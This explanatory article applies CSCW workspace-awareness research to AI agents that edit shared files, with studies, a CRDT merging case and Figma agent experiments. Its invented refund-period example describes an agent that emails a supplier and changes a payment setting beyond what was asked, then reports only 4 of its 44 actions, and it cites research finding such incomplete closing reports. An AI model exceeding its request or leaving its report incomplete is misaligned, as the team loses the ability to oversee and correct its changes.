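# Workspace awareness of AI agents: how teams keep track of what agents do and change

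## What is workspace awareness?

Workspace awareness is a person's up-to-the-moment understanding of where somebody else is working in a shared workspace, what they are doing there, and what they will probably do next. The idea was developed in the 1990s in computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how people work together through computers. It was meant for groupware, software that lets people in different places edit the same document or drawing. Teams now also share such material with AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, through tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser, and it often works while nobody is watching. People still need to know what has happened to their shared material, but several of the ways they keep track of colleagues' work don't work with agents.

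### The definition and its limits

*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) defines workspace awareness as an "up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction" with a shared workspace. A shared workspace is a bounded place where people can see and handle the things their task involves, such as a whiteboard or a map on a table. *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware*, also by Gutwin and Greenberg, gives the example of a drugstore counter.

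The definition covers only people and how they act on the workspace, so it includes knowing that a colleague is busy filling a gap in a drawing, but not knowing that the gap exists. It is also limited to the task, in space and in time. It excludes knowing who is in the office and free to talk, and following whose turn it is to speak in a conversation. Within these limits, workspace awareness answers simple questions about who, what, where, when and how.

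Gutwin and Greenberg narrow the scope further to groups of two to five people who work at the same time from different places on medium-sized flat surfaces. These groups make and arrange things, for example by laying out a page or planning a timeline, and their members move back and forth between individual and shared work. Gutwin and Greenberg acknowledge that larger groups and other tasks can also involve workspace awareness, but few large groups work simultaneously on one surface.

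According to AcaWiki's *The Problem with 'Awareness'*, a summary of an essay by Schmidt, researchers in the field used the word "awareness" for anything from general knowledge to the exchange of instant messages, and often did not say what the awareness was of. Gutwin and Greenberg at least specify this. The limits they set on the concept also make it possible to see where an agent fits the old concept and where it does not.

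### Situation awareness and the perception-action cycle

Workspace awareness derives from situation awareness, a concept that came out of military aviation. Fighter pilots back from a skirmish would describe having stayed one step ahead of the aircraft or having felt that everything moved too quickly to control. Researchers later applied the concept to air traffic control and anaesthesia. Endsley's 1995 account, which Gutwin and Greenberg adopt, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and predicting what they will do in the near future. For example, an air traffic controller perceives two aircraft and their altitudes on a crowded screen, comprehends that they are too close together, and predicts where each will be a minute from now.

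Gutwin and Greenberg treat workspace awareness as a special case of situation awareness in which people have too little information rather than too much. A pilot in combat has more information than anyone could take in. Two people sorting slides side by side on a light table would easily keep track of each other, but if they sort the slides through groupware, they lose most of what they would have seen and heard. Designers therefore work mainly at the levels of perception and comprehension, getting information to people in a form they can use. Agents can cause both problems. A colleague may see nothing while the agent works, and afterwards face a record of every step it took, far longer than she cares to read.

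Awareness also goes out of date because the workspace keeps changing. Staying aware is rarely the task itself, so people have to update their knowledge while doing other work. To explain how they do this, Gutwin and Greenberg use the perception-action cycle, a model that the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. What a person already knows directs where they look, and what they see changes what they know, which then directs where they look next. For example, a pilot who expects another aircraft becomes sensitive to slight variations in the view that would otherwise mean nothing. The model implies that people who have been away don't know where to look first, because without a recent picture of the work they have few expectations to guide them.

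### How people pick it up from one another

Gutwin and Greenberg distinguish three ways people gather this knowledge: from other people's bodies, from the objects those people handle, and from what they say and signal on purpose.

Consequential communication is what others learn from seeing or hearing someone act when that person did not intend to inform them. In the standard example, which Gutwin and Greenberg take from Norman, an airliner's captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear lever, and the first officer notices without paying particular attention. People rely on this heavily. Segal, who named the mechanism, reported that the pilots in his study spent over 60% of their time looking across at a partner's display while the partner was operating it.

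Feedthrough is what people learn from a change in an object. When someone presses a button, the system's feedback to that person can also inform anyone else who sees the object change. In the Calgary air traffic control centre that Gutwin and Greenberg observed, the departures controller cannot follow everything the arrivals controller does. But she can see an aircraft's status on her display switch from "approaching" to "landed" and infer what her colleague has just done. Feedthrough still works when the person who acted is out of sight or has left.

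Intentional communication is speech and gesture meant to tell somebody something. Colleagues may say directly what they are doing, usually because someone asked. They also overhear one another. For example, navigation teams on navy ships talk over an open circuit, and senior members listen in to check on junior ones. People also keep up a running commentary while they work, addressed to nobody in particular.

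That last habit is a central observation of *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992), which studies how staff in London Underground control rooms deal with crises. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* summarizes their earlier paper on the Bakerloo Line. A line controller manages the gaps between trains and revises the timetable when something goes wrong. An information assistant sits at the same desk and makes announcements to passengers. Both can see a long strip of lights that shows where the trains are, as Martin explains in *Control Rooms*. The assistant often makes an announcement almost directly after the controller acts, with hardly a word between the two.

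They manage this because each makes their work easy for the other to follow. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000) write in *Technology and social interaction* that staff have no time to brief one another in an emergency, yet must all act on compatible versions of events. A controller who radios a driver therefore pronounces certain words so that the rest of the room can overhear them, and controllers talk through changes aloud while rescheduling trains. The assistant listens while apparently busy with something else, which is why Heath and Luff call the monitoring "surreptitious". The assistant also signals to the controller. In one episode, the controller was on the telephone and ignoring a crisis on the train line, so the assistant tried to catch his attention by glancing rapidly between the line display and a monitor.

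A muttered timetable number is hard to assign to one mechanism, because it looks like a by-product of the controller's work, yet he mutters it partly for the assistant's benefit. *Configuring Awareness* (Heath, Svensson and colleagues, 2002) describes how people design their activities to draw others' attention unobtrusively to things they might otherwise miss. Doing that well takes some idea of who is within earshot and what they need. According to AcaWiki's summary, Heath and Luff argue that the cues make sense only to a listener who has followed the day's delays and repairs so far, which is Neisser's cycle in other terms. They also warned against giving each person a private display, because colleagues can learn much less from someone's glance at a private screen than from a glance at a shared board.

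These are close observations of a few experienced teams who sit in one room. They show that people work this way, but do not measure how much each channel contributes or how well a team would do with a substitute.

### What people use it for

Gutwin and Greenberg name five activities that workspace awareness helps. They based the list on earlier studies and on their own observations of groups doing puzzles, newspaper layout and air traffic control.

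- Management of coupling, which means the shifts between working alone and working together. Dealers in a trading room keep an eye on their colleagues and time a remark for the moment when the other person finishes writing out a ticket.
- Simplification of communication. If two people know what the other can see, one of them can ask "do you think that it will fit?" and need not describe the piece, the tower and the place at the top.
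- Coordination of actions. People who draw on one sheet of paper steer their hands around each other's, and people who can see which objects their colleagues are using have less need of software that locks those objects.
- Anticipation. Calgary controllers often place the cursor over an incoming aircraft before the regional controller has handed it over.
- Assistance. In one puzzle session a player placed a piece that her partner still needed, before the partner had asked for it.

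In their early paper *Workspace Awareness for Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (1996) call the benefits subtle but think they can markedly improve a group's effectiveness over a session. Most of the five benefits depend on timing. The dealer's remark and the controller's cursor are useful only if the knowledge arrives while the other person is still working.

### Why software starves people of it

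People maintain workspace awareness with almost no effort when they work face to face. It is harder in groupware, and Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons. First, screens, mice and speakers carry only a fraction of what people see and hear around a table. Second, actions in software give off less information. Someone who picks up an object and carries it away makes a large movement that lasts a second or two, whereas someone who selects it and presses the delete key barely moves, and the object disappears. Third, groupware systems hold information about their users that they never display. In software, somebody has to decide to show each cue and then build it, even for something like a reaching arm, which anyone at a physical table would see.

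Scrolling makes it even harder to keep track of others. In a shared drawing program, two people may have different parts of the sheet on their screens, so each sees the other's work only where the views overlap. Gutwin and Greenberg remark that reproducing this in a real room would mean putting blinders on the group, blocking their ears and standing them right up against their own part of the drawing. Scrolling across to see what a colleague is doing takes longer than a glance and loses one's own place. Once people have lost track of each other, they have to ask what the others are doing.

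### What is different about an agent

A tool call is an action that an agent takes through a tool, such as reading a file, editing one or sending a message. A session is one continuous run on a task, from the request to the closing report, the message in which the agent describes what it did. The software around the agent records its tool calls in an action log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a format for such records, asks for the log to be as complete as that software can make it, with the prompts, reasoning and replies as well as every tool call with its arguments and results. Few people would read such a log from end to end. An activity feed is a list of selected and grouped events, made for people to read. A diff shows the differences between two versions of the same material.

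An agent has no body, so people can't see its movements unless a designer makes them visible. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* with a small character that moved about the canvas of the design program Figma as the agent worked. All ten designers in their first study could anticipate the agent's next steps, though they were sitting in front of it at the time. An agent also works faster than people read, and it can run in many copies. The 28.5 million tool calls in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions from public code repositories, include calls that involve subagents, which take on part of the main agent's job. An agent also writes the closing report on its own work, whereas research on trust in automation had always assumed that a designer chose what the operator would see, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans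 They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The agent doesn't write the action log, because the surrounding software records each call as the agent makes it.

### An example: the refund period

In an invented example, four people run an online shop. One looks after the website, one answers customers, one keeps the accounts and one deals with suppliers. They keep the site's code, policy pages and email templates in a shared repository, which stores files along with every earlier version. One night the person in charge of the website asks an agent to shorten the refund period from 30 days to 14, then goes to bed.

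By morning the agent has finished, and its action log lists 44 actions: 24 reads, 9 edits, 8 commands and 3 actions outside the shared repository. In those 3, the agent changed a help page, changed a setting at the payment provider and emailed a supplier. The agent mentions 4 of the 44 actions in its closing report, or one in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found about the same proportion across several thousand real coding sessions.

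The four owners were all asleep, so they learned nothing through consequential communication. They can still learn about the 9 edits through feedthrough if they open the right files or look at a diff. The 24 reads left no changes to notice later, although they would show which of the shop's rules the agent had consulted before rewriting them. The person who keeps the accounts will find the new payment setting if she opens that page, and the supplier heard about the change before three of the four owners did. The agent intentionally communicated only through the email and a closing report addressed to one person.

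A group of four is the size Gutwin and Greenberg had in mind, and the repository, though nothing like a tabletop, is a bounded place with visible objects. Two of their other limits do not hold here. No one followed the work in real time, so the owners need change awareness, the ability to track what others changed while one was away. Also, 3 of the 44 actions took effect outside the workspace, which the original definition does not cover.

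## What does a team need to know about an agent's activity?

The four owners of the online shop don't all need to hear about all 44 things the agent did overnight. To choose which ones to report, it helps to know what people normally keep track of when they share a task. Gutwin and Greenberg divide this workspace awareness into elements, each answering an everyday question. Ten elements concern the present and six concern the past.

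Gutwin and Greenberg call the elements commonsense and chose them because the same few appeared repeatedly in earlier research. The first two columns of the table below are theirs, and the third adapts each question to an agent.

| Element | Question about a person | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Is a session running, waiting for an answer or finished? |
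| Identity | Who is participating? Who is that? | Which agent, which model and which session? |
| Authorship | Who is doing that? | Did a person or an agent make this edit, and under whose account? |
| Action | What are they doing? | Which tool call is running, and what does it amount to? |
| Intention | What goal is that action part of? | Which part of the request does this step serve? |
| Artifact | What object are they working on? | Which file, page or setting does the call affect? |
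| Location | Where are they working? | Which folder, document or outside service is it working in? |
| Gaze | Where are they looking? | What is it reading? |
| View | Where can they see? | What is in its context? |
| Reach | Where can they reach? | What do its permissions let it change? |
| Action history (how) | How did that operation happen? | Which calls, in which order, produced this result? |
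| Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | Which edits, by people and by agents, led to this version? |
| Event history | When did that event happen? | When did the call run, and what had already changed by then? |
| Presence history | Who was here, and when? | Which sessions ran while everyone was away? |
| Location history | Where has a person been? | Which files and services did the session use? |
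| Action history (what) | What has a person been doing? | What did the session do overall? |

Some rows are easier to fill in for an agent than for a person. Groupware users often have to guess from the position of a colleague's pointer which object she is working on, but an agent's call to edit a file includes the file's name.

The rows about the past matter more than they used to. Gutwin and Greenberg list display techniques only for the present, but someone who slept through a session has to begin with the past. "Action history" appears twice, once for what somebody has been doing and once for how an operation happened, and that distinction also becomes important. At the shop, it takes one line to report that the agent shortened the refund period, but explaining how it did so could take 44 lines.

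### Presence, identity and authorship

Teammates need to know whether an agent is running, waiting or finished, and if it is waiting, for whom. A colleague who stops typing is still present and may resume at any moment, but an agent that has asked a question does nothing until somebody answers, unless it left a command running. The session's record and permissions remain, but the shared material stays as it is. A single question about sale items could hold up the shop's agent from one in the morning until breakfast, even if any of the four owners could have answered it.

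Gutwin and Greenberg excluded availability from workspace awareness, but it is hard to exclude when an agent depends on people's answers. In *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 systems in which people and software analyse data together, and classified 207 agents, describing people and programs in the same terms. They propose reducing people's mental load by letting them tell a software agent when they are available.

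A name or a picture is enough to identify a person. An agent's name usually refers to a product, so a team may also need to know which model is behind it and which session is at work. The model matters because people interpret what they see partly through what they know of the participants, as Gutwin and Greenberg point out. The website owner may have learned over several months that the agent is careful with prices but careless with dates. If the vendor then puts a new model behind the same name, she can no longer rely on what she learned. Two sessions with the same name and avatar may have no record of each other's work, so a colleague who wants to stop one, or to find out how an edit came about, has to know which session it was.

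Authorship is the hardest of these to apply to agents. Gutwin and Greenberg define it as the link between an action and the person who carries it out, but when an agent works through a person's account, a file's history may show only that person's name. For example, the colleague who answers customers opens the returns page, sees the website owner's name on a rewrite made at midnight, and assumes that she considered every sentence. He asks her why the exception for faulty goods is gone, but an agent made the edit and she didn't know the exception had existed.

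The usual ways of showing who made a change don't help with agents. Gutwin and Greenberg mention colouring new text by its author, but a system that identifies authors by account will give the agent's text the owner's colour. They also call the nearness of someone's pointer to a change a strong clue to who made it, but an agent that edits files directly has no pointer. A complete answer to who made a change would name the agent that made the edit, the account it used and the person who asked for the work. In the groups that Gutwin and Greenberg studied, these were nearly always one person, so a single name was enough. Outside systems make this harder because their records may show only the account.

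### What an agent reads, has in view and can change

Colleagues can only estimate what a person is looking at. Her pointer's position is a reasonable clue, and some video systems show the direction of her eyes. An agent reads through tool calls, so the action log can list exactly what it opened, as it does for the 24 reads at the shop. The list doesn't show which passages affected the result, since one call may bring in a long file in which only one sentence mattered. It is more informative about what the agent didn't read. If the agent never opened the file with the supplier's terms, and nobody pasted them into the request, then its email to the supplier wasn't based on the current wording.

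An agent's view is its context, the text that the language model receives as input when it produces the next step. This includes the request, any standing instructions, and the files and messages it has read so far. The context holds a copy of each file from the moment the agent read it, unlike a person's view of a shared drawing, which changes as others draw. If a colleague corrects a file ten minutes after the agent reads it, the agent may go on working from the old version. In long sessions, the surrounding software may also shorten or drop earlier material, so something the agent read at the start may no longer be in view.

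Knowing what a partner can see lets people speak briefly. In *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave designers a small window showing the camera picture of themselves that their AI design partner was receiving. The AI was partly staged by two hidden experimenters, who ran the conversation and passed prompts to generative models. One of them used what the camera and the canvas showed. Twenty participants worked both with and without this arrangement, and communication was significantly more fluent with it. But the window appeared only when the AI had the extra information, so the study can't separate the benefit of a better-informed AI, which was its subject, from the benefit of people knowing what the AI could see.

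Reach differs most from its original meaning. Gutwin and Greenberg included it because people can sometimes change things beyond what they can see. In one of their systems, a miniature overview let users handle objects anywhere in the workspace, even parts not on their main screen. An agent can likewise change files it has never read, for example with one command that replaces a phrase throughout a folder. Unlike users of that overview, an agent may also be able to change things outside the workspace.

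At the shop, the agent had permissions for the repository, the help page, the payment provider and outgoing email. Suppose the website owner watches the repository, a colleague opens the help page once or twice a week, the person who keeps the accounts checks the payment settings every few months, and nobody reads the sent mail. The agent acted once in each of the last three places, but it could have done more than those three actions show. If the key that let it change a payment setting also allows refunds, it could have issued refunds all night, and no repository diff would have shown them. A log shows only the permissions an agent has used, so the team has to check the permissions themselves to learn what else it can do.

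### Who asked, and why

None of the sixteen elements covers who requested an action. A small group laying out a newspaper page hardly needs this information, because the members have taken on the task together and divided it up aloud, and each acts on her own account. But an agent acts because someone asked it to, and a colleague who finds a surprising change needs to know who asked before she can object, agree or find out what the change was for. When a team shares an agent, one session may combine requests from several people.

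Research on agents has rarely had to address whose wishes an agent is following. Stähle and colleagues found that only two of the papers they reviewed described systems with several stakeholders, and the question would seldom come up in the others.

Schmidt (2016), a long-standing critic of awareness research, argues in *Treacherous Ground* that researchers can't explain how people accomplish work together if they leave out how an organisation divides tasks, assigns responsibility and sets standards. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that it would be misleading to classify what people do by their bodily movements. An author, a bank clerk and a grocer do move differently, but to describe their work one has to follow what happens to the manuscript, the cash and the groceries. Schmidt also cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's contrast between a man writing his signature and a man signing a peace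 treaty. An action log provides the first kind of description. It can show that the agent replaced "30" with "14" in a template, but one has to know about the shop to understand that this changed what it promises its customers.

The intention element covers some of the "why" because it connects an action to a goal. An agent's goal, though, has at least two layers: what the person asked for and what the agent took the request to include. The website owner asked for a shorter refund period, and the agent treated emailing the supplier as part of that job, which she may not have intended. A colleague would need to see the original request next to the action to notice the difference. The reason for the request may not be in the workspace at all. If the owners had talked over lunch about people returning clothes after a holiday, the agent could report the goal correctly without knowing why they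 wanted it.

### Plans and the future

Gutwin and Greenberg left the future out of their tables. They argue that people can learn about the past and present from what they perceive, but must infer and predict the future, which designers are unlikely to be able to help with. However, while intention in the table means the goal that an action belongs to, in their list of display techniques it means "What is she going to do?" They suggest showing a colleague's movements smoothly enough for others to predict them, and letting people mark the objects they plan to work on.

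Many agents write out a plan before they start, which is a more detailed version of that mark. An interface can display the plan as written, without inferring anything. This somewhat weakens the original reason for leaving out the future, but somebody still has to judge how likely the agent is to follow its plan, and agents do abandon plans. A person reaching for a pair of scissors gives better evidence of what comes next, because the act has already begun.

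Plans can also be too general to warn anyone. If the shop agent's plan had said "Update the refund period everywhere", the owners might not have guessed that "everywhere" included a supplier's inbox. A plan also warns people only if they read it before the agent carries it out. The owners were asleep, so they could read the plan only afterward, when it was still useful for comparing what the agent had set out to do with the result.

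Some information about what an agent will do is more reliable. If an agent starts at two every morning, the system has the schedule and can show the next run as a fact. The software around the agent can also make a plan binding by refusing any tool call outside the steps a person has approved. Colleagues can then rely on the plan because it limits what the agent can do.

### Which elements deserve screen space

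Showing all sixteen elements for each agent would soon fill a screen, and Gutwin and Greenberg don't think a designer should support them all equally. In their view, people who interact more closely need more specific information about each other, and the display has to update an element more often if it changes more often. An element that never changes may not need to be displayed. For example, if everyone always works in an assigned area, a system has little reason to show locations.

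At the shop, the test of interaction gives different results for different owners. If the website owner edits the returns page while the agent rewrites the email templates, she needs to know which file it is changing at that moment. The colleague who deals with suppliers isn't working with the agent, so he needs only one line about the new terms. However, an agent can change how much someone needs to know with a single tool call. When it emailed the supplier, it began acting in the colleague's part of the business, and he had no reason to be watching for it.

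Under the test of change, a display of an agent's activity would update constantly, because the agent's action, artifact, location and gaze can all change with every tool call. The danger with human colleagues was that the display would fall behind their work, but with an agent, readers can't keep up with the display. A description that changes less often, such as "editing the email templates", is more useful, as long as anyone who wants the details can see them.

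The agent's model, requester and permissions should be listed in a fixed place where anyone can look them up, and people should be notified when any of them changes. Because they usually stay the same for a whole session, a designer who followed the rule might leave them out. But the rule works only if people already know the facts that don't change. Members of a group know their own assigned areas, but nobody at the shop has learned the agent's permissions just by working alongside it.

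Neither test accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. The payment setting changed once, in a place where the person who keeps the accounts seldom works, so both tests give it almost no space. Yet it may be the only change of the night that affects money directly. If we also consider potential harm, the best candidates for a permanent place on the screen are the state of the session, the person who asked for it and a short description of the current work. Reads and context can stay hidden until someone asks for them. A change outside the workspace should go straight to the person responsible for whatever the agent changed. Gutwin and Greenberg's tests support part of this allocation, but the weight given to harm is a judgement without experimental support.

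### Is awareness something a system can deliver?

All of this treats awareness as information that a system can sort and hand out. Schmidt objected to this in a 2002 essay. He started from field studies of control rooms and similar workplaces, which had found that people "take heed of the context of their joint effort" without stopping one another to ask or remind (quoted in Schmidt and Randall, 2016, *Preface to the Special Issue on 'Reconsidering "Awareness" in CSCW'*). Awareness in this sense is part of how competent people do their jobs, and it is always someone's awareness of a particular thing during particular work. According to AcaWiki's summary, Schmidt wanted the field to examine how displaying one's own work and monitoring other people's become so subtly attuned.

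Schmidt later decided that he had not gone far enough. In *Treacherous Ground* he admits that the essay denied that awareness was a separate thing but then went on to discuss "awareness practices". He now compares awareness to care. Someone who does a job carefully isn't doing two things, and nobody would study carefulness apart from any job. He believes the word "awareness" has led researchers to look for techniques that many workplaces share, when they should be studying the skills by which practitioners know what to pay attention to.

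Suppose the shop's display contains the line "refund setting changed, 2:14 a.m." The person who keeps the accounts sees at once that customers who bought something three weeks ago, under the old refund terms, can no longer get automatic refunds, but the colleague who deals with suppliers could learn almost nothing from the same line.

*Supporting Effortless Coordination* (Gross, 2013) traces awareness research to two roots, ethnography and technology, and the disagreement roughly follows that division. Schmidt's *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW* had already described growing scepticism about how much field studies contribute to system design. Designers have to decide what to put on the screen, and they treat the elements of Gutwin and Greenberg's framework as a checklist. Gutwin and Greenberg say they did not mean the framework as a prescriptive guide. They also concede that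 displays only make information available, and that people may still misinterpret it.

Their example is the miniature overview, which they tried on newspaper layouts. The first version showed only objects moving. They checked it against the elements and found that it gave too little information about location, activity and identity, so they added rectangles for what each person could see, small pointers and, later, portraits. In their evaluations, the later versions were more useful for some tasks. This is modest evidence for the checklist, since a designer might well have noticed the missing names without one.

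Greenberg and Gutwin (2016) point out in *Implications of We-Awareness to the Design of Distributed Groupware Tools* that groupware conveys only what someone has built it to convey. They say designers therefore have to ask how technology can capture the information, what it will lose or alter along the way, whether the information will arrive in time, and how to represent it. Schmidt accepts that tools for small groups working together in real time pose an important problem, and that this problem was a rational motive for discussing awareness.

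The designers' reply is stronger when one party is an agent, because colleagues can't glance across at an agent or overhear it. They can see what it read only if someone builds a way to show them. But one of the difficulties Greenberg and Gutwin describe becomes smaller. An agent's tool calls are already digital, so the software can record them with little loss. Most of the loss comes later, when someone decides what to show.

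Schmidt's objection still applies to the people who have to interpret what they see, and it also points to something agents lack. The Underground controllers spoke up when they judged that others needed to hear. To do anything similar, an agent would need information about who is responsible for what and what each person already knows. A checklist can remind a designer to supply some of that information, but it can't supply the judgement about when to tell the person who keeps the accounts about something.

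Schmidt also points out that people in manufacturing, health care and construction typically coordinate without continually aligning their intentions. Schmidt and Randall say that organisations design procedures for this purpose, such as workflows, production schedules and project plans, but that these procedures need people's ordinary awareness as a background. Such procedures suit an agent that works at night. A rule that only the bookkeeper may approve changes to the payment settings would protect her even while she slept, which no display of the sixteen elements could do.

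## How can people see an agent working in a shared editor?

When a colleague and an agent have the same document open, the colleague can watch the agent work if the editor uses presence indicators to show where the agent is and displays each change as the agent makes it (live feedthrough).

### Presence indicators

A presence indicator is a sign in the interface that shows who is active and where. An avatar in the corner of the window shows that someone has the document open. A named cursor marks where they are working, and a selection highlight colours the words or object they have selected. A status line describes what they are doing, such as "rewriting the returns section".

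An editor can draw a person's cursor because it tracks her mouse and keyboard. An agent that edits through tool calls doesn't use a mouse or keyboard, so the editor has to work out its position from the calls. If the agent calls a tool that changes paragraph six, the editor draws the agent's cursor there.

Early indicators were cruder. *From Awareness to TeamRooms, GroupWeb and TurboTurtle* (Cockburn, Greenberg and colleagues, 1995) describes Peepholes, a program that showed an icon for each colleague. The icon was bold while the colleague was using their computer and turned grey after a few idle minutes. Peepholes measured only the time since the last activity, so it couldn't distinguish someone who had left the room from someone who was sitting there reading. Similarly, when an agent's cursor stops moving, people can't tell from the cursor whether the agent is running a long command, waiting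 for an answer or finished. The software around the agent usually has this information, though, and can show it in a status line.

According to *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), Google Docs and Overleaf don't show people when a co-writer is prompting the built-in AI tool. Once the co-writer accepts the result, it looks like any other text. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) presents an editor in which agents answer in comments that all co-writers can read.

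### What awareness displays did for human pairs

The best controlled evidence for such displays comes from 1990s studies of people working with each other. Gutwin, Roseman and Greenberg first tried several displays in a realistic groupware application and found, in a qualitative study, that some gave people part of the information they needed. Gutwin and Greenberg (1998), in *The Effects of Workspace Awareness Support*, then measured the effect of one display, the radar view.

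In one experiment, 20 pairs of people assembled pipelines in a drawing space four times as wide and four times as high as the screen. Each person had a miniature of the whole space in a corner of the screen. Half the pairs had a plain overview, which showed a person's own position but not her partner's, and updated an object's position only after her partner let go of it. The other half had a radar view, which also showed a rectangle around the part of the space the partner could see, both people's pointers, and objects as they moved.

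Each pair did three tasks. In Follow, one person had a map and led the other to ten joints that needed welding. In Copy, one person had a picture of a structure and the other had to build the same thing at the far end of the space. In Direct, one person had a map but could not move around, and talked the other through adding six pieces. The words in the table are those the pairs used to give directions or identify pieces.

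| Task | Time, radar view | Time, overview | Words, radar view | Words, overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.21 min | 4.58 min | 99 | 221 |
| Copy | 3.36 min | 3.12 min | 129 | 73 |
| Direct | 3.19 min | 4.39 min | 224 | 281 |

The differences in time were significant for Follow and Direct, but the difference in words was significant only for Follow. People's ratings of their own effort did not differ significantly. The pairs later swapped displays, and all 38 people who answered preferred the radar view overall. Pairs who moved from the radar view to the overview became slower at Follow and Direct, even though they had already practised both.

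The radar view helped in Follow and Direct because it let people do the tasks differently. In Follow, the welder steered her rectangle onto her partner's and needed few directions. In Direct, the person with the map could see a wrong turn as it began and correct it. With the overview, she often found out only after her partner had dropped a piece in the wrong place. The radar view didn't help in Copy, partly because pairs with the overview could also point out a piece by moving it. Many pairs with the radar view also described the pieces aloud anyway, and one leader said she kept forgetting that they could both see the same view.

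The Direct task is the most like supervising an agent, since one person gives instructions and sees the other's work only through a display. But the gain depended on a partner who could stop when told to. If an agent doesn't process corrections until it has finished, the person watching sees the mistake earlier but can act on it only by ending the session. Gutwin and Greenberg also warn that they chose tasks that relied heavily on location, and that real work would mix these with activities that the display doesn't help.

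### Why an agent can erase a colleague's typing

People can work beside an agent only if the editor keeps both their changes and the agent's. Suppose the online shop's returns page contains the sentence "We refund orders within 30 days." The website owner has asked an agent to shorten the period, and the colleague who answers customers also has the page open.

1. The agent reads the page.
2. While the model is generating a new version, the colleague inserts "all" before "orders".
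3. The agent replaces the whole page with its version, which contains "We refund orders within 14 days."

The agent deleted the colleague's word without being told to, because it rewrote the page from a copy made before she typed it. Programmers call this a lost update. The longer the model takes to generate the new page, the more of her typing can disappear.

Sim, a company whose product lets several people and an AI agent write in the same files, says that in its first version the agent replaced the document each time the model produced more text. This worked well for a person editing alone, but as soon as a second person began typing, her words kept vanishing.

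Sending only the change is safer, but the agent then has to identify where the change goes. It can't do this reliably by counting words. In the original sentence "30" is the fifth word, but after the colleague's edit the fifth word is "within". An instruction to replace word five with "14" would then produce "We refund all orders 14 30 days."

A CRDT, short for conflict-free replicated data type, avoids counting. It is a way of storing shared data so that people can change their own copies at the same time and software can merge the copies afterwards. Each piece of text receives a permanent identity when someone inserts it, and later operations refer to that identity. Real systems identify individual characters, but whole words make the example shorter:

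- The colleague's operation is to insert "all" after the item "refund".
- The agent's operation is to delete the item "30" and insert "14" after the item "within".

Neither operation depends on a count, so they can arrive in either order and both screens will still show "We refund all orders within 14 days." Any two copies that have received the same set of operations contain the same text.

Sim uses Yjs, a software library for CRDTs. When a person types a letter, the editor sends only the smallest operation that describes the change. A language model produces text rather than operations, so Sim has to compare versions to find what the agent changed. If it compared the agent's text with the live page, it would treat words a colleague had added in the meantime as text to remove. Sim therefore makes a private copy of the page when the agent starts writing, compares each new piece of the agent's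 text with that copy, and applies only the difference to the live page. Other people's edits don't reach the private copy, so every difference comes from the agent.

The agent's operations then travel to colleagues' screens the way a person's keystrokes do, so everyone sees the text appear as the agent writes it. Sim did not have to build a separate live display. People who press undo expect to reverse their own last edit, not the agent's, so Sim keeps the agent's operations out of their undo history. They therefore need another way to remove a paragraph the agent wrote.

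Sim tested its method by linking two editors and having someone's edits arrive between pieces of the agent's text. Both copies ended up identical in every case, though these were the company's own tests. The person who started the agent may be the one who most wants to correct it, but she can't edit on her own screen until it finishes. Her colleagues can still edit on theirs.

### What merging doesn't solve

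Two edits can merge cleanly and still contradict each other. While the agent changes the return window from 30 days to 14, the colleague might add, "If you bought a gift three weeks ago, you can still return it." The edits touch different words, so the merge succeeds and every screen shows the same page, with two incompatible return policies. A CRDT guarantees only that the copies match, so it doesn't prevent contradictions like this.

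If the agent and the colleague both change the same number, the result looks worse but does less harm. Suppose the agent replaces "30" with "14" while the colleague replaces it with "21". The edits remove the old number but keep both new ones, so the page reads "within 14 21 days". Anyone who reads the sentence will notice the error, whereas the contradiction about gifts could stay on the page for months.

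Text can also survive but end up in the wrong place. In a test by Sim's developers, the agent deleted a paragraph while someone was editing it, and Yjs kept her text and attached it to whatever remained nearby. The developers had written the test to confirm that her edit would disappear with the paragraph. Keeping the text is better than losing it, but a sentence about faulty goods might end up under the delivery charges.

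An agent working in a private copy has a harder time avoiding contradictions, because the colleague's new sentence never reaches that copy. To account for her edit, the agent would need to be told about it while working, including who made it.

### Designers working alongside an agent

Son and colleagues studied what happens with and without that information. Their Figma agent appeared on the canvas as a small moving character and could perform 38 operations, such as creating a rectangle or changing a font. It took a spoken request, made a plan, and then worked in cycles, each of which changed the canvas and produced a short message.

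In the first study, 10 professional designers spent 15 minutes working with the agent on one section of a web page and 25 minutes on a whole page. Five noticed while it was working that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their instructions had been unclear. One designer saw the direction it was taking with the top of the page and began collecting reference images for the next section. Another said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

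Watching the agent work made the designers want to join in. Most wanted to copy parts of the unfinished work or demonstrate a change by making it themselves. But the agent tracked the canvas as a whole without separating its own changes from the designer's, so it sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits. Designers who had experienced this stopped intervening while it worked. Six of the ten also said that earlier experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt.

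The second version, CLEO, kept track of who had changed what. After each cycle, it compared the expected results of its tool calls with the actual canvas and attributed any differences to the designer. It was instructed to preserve the designer's changes and to revise its plan only if they conflicted with the plan's general direction. However, CLEO received full details only for the outermost layer of objects, so it could more easily miss changes to anything nested inside them.

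Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks of 30 and 40 minutes. On a second day, they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each one complete run of the agent on a request, and noted everything the designer did during each turn. Designers watched the agent for at least part of the turn in 70.2% of turns, and left it alone to do something else for at least part of the turn in 69.41%. They gave it new spoken instructions in 26.67% of turns and stopped it in 7.06%.

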